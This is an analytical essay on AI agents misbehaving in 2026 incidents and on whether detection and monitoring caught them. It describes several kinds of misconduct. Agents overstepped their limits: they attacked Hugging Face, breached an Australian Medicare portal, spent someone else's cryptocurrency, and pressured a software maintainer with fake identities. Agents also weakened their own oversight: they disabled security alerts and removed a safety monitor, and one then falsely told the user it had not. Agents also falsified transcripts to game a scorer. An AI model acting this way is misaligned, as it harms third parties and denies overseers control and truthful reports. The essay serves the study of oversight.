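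Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour independently. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Many had tasks that happened to be impossible. They already had the answers the test wanted but believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, and the hack couldn't have improved their results.

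These agents did not aim to take over anything. Some recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data.

But the agents did work on falsifying the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. This makes it less reassuring that METR's catalogue contained no effective tampering with records. It also complicates an early judgement by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who said the incident showed no sign of scheming or trying to mislead users, according to Fortune (2026). The agents meant to deceive a scoring program rather than a person, but investigators rely on the same transcripts.

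The independent investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators also didn't examine how OpenAI had detected or handled the incident, so the chronology of its response comes mainly from OpenAI's own account.

After the hack, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model mainly responsible and paused some of its training. It then extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which hadn't covered these tests. After a severe alert, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under that rule, the alert of 27 June might have stopped the test if someone had classed it as severe.

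OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This test slightly favors the monitor, because OpenAI had improved it using what it learned from the incident. The academic Stephen Casper told Scientific American that monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions should be standard, and he was surprised that OpenAI had only just added it.

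In July, OpenAI cleared the agents' messages and closed the routes it knew about. But the research model had been in training while the first message board existed, and new copies of it soon built another. In Gruetzemacher's terms, OpenAI had contained the agents without neutralising the cause, then lifted the containment after two days.

### Cases that OpenAI found by looking back

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched its old records for similar behaviour and began publishing what it found. It had published 19 incidents by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. In one June case, which OpenAI discovered in September, an agent paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency after reasoning that the owner had effectively abandoned it.

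Another agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had refused it access. It repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical but carried on. The automated grader didn't consistently object, and marked some of the agent's answers correct.

The Australian government learned of its own case from an OpenAI email. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September, it emailed a Services Australia address for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency read the message for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's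 office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

The whole process took about 92 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it, and the government took the last nine to pass on the news. OpenAI said it had used the 29 days to validate and investigate the facts, according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

The harm was small. The agent saw non-public statistics and file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The government's own systems missed the breach, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese acknowledged (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026), and Australia might never have known about it without OpenAI's search. The government set up a taskforce that is considering, among other things, whether anyone broke the law.

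### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

OpenAI found two cases in October much faster. On 3 October, an agent working on an internal task switched off automatic alerts to the security team. Three days later, another agent removed a safety monitor from a program it was copying, then told the user it hadn't. OpenAI disclosed both cases on 20 October and didn't rate either among its most severe incidents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

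Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and decided that routine coding instructions allowed them to weaken the safeguards. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said this could be a "benign" kind of over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI is now testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so.

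The company knew exactly what the agents had done and could read their reasoning, but it still couldn't tell whether the behavior was a bad habit or the beginning of something worse. The false denial doesn't settle the question, because a model may misreport its work without intending to deceive anyone. OpenBrain's safety team has a similar problem with its first clues about Agent-4.

### Tests that reached real people

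The British institute AISI had an incident of its own in July. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* reports that AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, describes how agents tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake online identities to press its maintainer to accept it.

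AISI detected the behaviour on 28 July, apparently within days of it happening, and had disclosed it by 6 August. It says no harm resulted. Dunton notes that neither Mythos 5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, was on sale in the configuration AISI tested.

In four other incidents at Anthropic, Claude reached the internet during hacking tests. A contractor had set up the tests incorrectly and told Claude it was in a simulation, so Claude had some reason to think its targets weren't real. Anthropic later searched its transcripts for similar cases, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

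| Case | How did people discover it? | How long did that take? | Who heard, and when? | What did people do? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim noticed the break-in, and an OpenAI alert led to the source | 9 days from the main break-in to identifying the source; about 8 weeks from the first signs | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | Quarantined one model, paused some training, extended monitoring | Stolen credentials, private code and some internal data |
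| Medicare portal | OpenAI searched old records | Up to 54 days | Services Australia after 83 days, the Prime Minister's office after about 92 | Investigated and secured the portal, set up a taskforce | Access to non-public statistics; no sign of access to patient records |
| Weakened monitoring | OpenAI found both cases internally | Days at most for the second; not published for the first | The public, 14 to 17 days after the events | Made monitors harder to disable, began new tests | None reported |
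| AISI's test | AISI detected it while testing | Apparently days at most | The public, within 9 days of detection | Investigated the runs and published what it found | None, according to AISI |

### Was the evidence clear?

The evidence in 2026, which included a crashed server, was often much more obvious than the first clues about Agent-4, but people still had trouble deciding what it meant. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff correctly identified which agents had caused the alert. Those agents were taking a hacking test, so suspicious activity could easily have looked like the test working as intended.

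Identifying the culprit was easier than it is for the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident nine days after the main break-in began, but only one day after it started looking properly. That supports METR's view that agents couldn't hide from an active investigation. But the agents were still running on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI had most of the records. Investigators would have had neither advantage if the agents had been running on hacked machines.

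### Did the companies stop using their models?

OpenAI stopped using the research model that drove the Hugging Face attack, but it had never planned to release that model. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently stayed on sale. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for this. Its tests suggested that the normal ChatGPT instructions and software could cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and the agents in the incident had been running without those protections.

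OpenAI also paused training of Astra, its next flagship model, for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold, according to an interview with its chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted by thezvi. Altman said it was a good time to slow down. By October Astra was the company's flagship, and an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor.

Real companies do respond to evidence that their AIs have misbehaved, but OpenAI's response was milder than OpenBrain's shutdown of Agent-4. OpenAI also had less reason to go that far, because its agents had cheated on a test and attacked another company but weren't trying to gain lasting power.

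### Did governments hear in time?

The British government found out quickly because its own institute was running the test. Australia waited 83 days to hear from OpenAI, while the agents in Robot Insurgency took only a week to spread worldwide. Officials with the power to order a shutdown can't use it if the company hasn't told them about the incident.

OpenAI agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months. Fortune (2026) reports that two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. 80,000 Hours points out that transparency laws in places such as California, New York and the European Union apply when a company starts selling a model to the public. They are therefore of limited help with internal agents like those that attacked Hugging Face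 and the Medicare portal.

In September, OpenAI introduced a system for investigating and disclosing misalignment. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* welcomed it but noted that it is internal and voluntary. A company that reports honestly under such a system also looks worse than one that doesn't search its records.

### Working detection, or only the clumsy failures?

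On the optimistic reading, these cases show that detection works. People found the misconduct, reconstructed it in detail and stopped it before it did serious damage. The agents wrote down what they were doing, and often their doubts about whether it was allowed. The biggest failure was that OpenAI hadn't turned on its existing monitors for these tests, which is much easier to fix than a lack of working monitors. The long list of incidents from May and June may also reflect how hard OpenAI searched afterwards more than how badly its agents behaved in those months.

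The pessimistic reading is that people know about these cases because the agents were clumsy enough to crash a server and break into a company that was watching its own systems. An agent that avoided both might never have appeared on a list. OpenAI's search also missed at least 12 websites that its agents had reached, which outside researchers found (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Both OpenAI and Anthropic had to admit that their incidents went further than they first reported (IT Pro, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

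Anthropic's search of its transcripts is good evidence for the optimists, but not conclusive. A search that catches only half of all serious incidents would find all four known ones about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). These four were also fairly easy to find, since the first scan looked for signs of internet access and all of them involved it. The search could have missed an agent that did something harmful entirely inside Anthropic's own network.

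Training could also make the remaining misconduct harder to see. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the 2026 International AI Safety Report, argues in an essay cited by Forlini that an automated grader rewards the cheats it misses, making them more likely, but not the ones it spots. Repeated often enough, this would leave a model with the cheats that graders don't notice. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind its research model, and that training had then reinforced it.

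A list of discovered incidents can't show which reading is right, because under either one the known cases would be those people were able to detect. Companies can learn more by planting misconduct and counting how much of it their monitors catch. Rein did a small version of this during three weeks at Anthropic, and the results partly support each reading, since a skilled human could get past the monitors but the models of the time were poor at planning how to do so. METR intended to repeat the exercise later in 2026 with any companies willing to take part.
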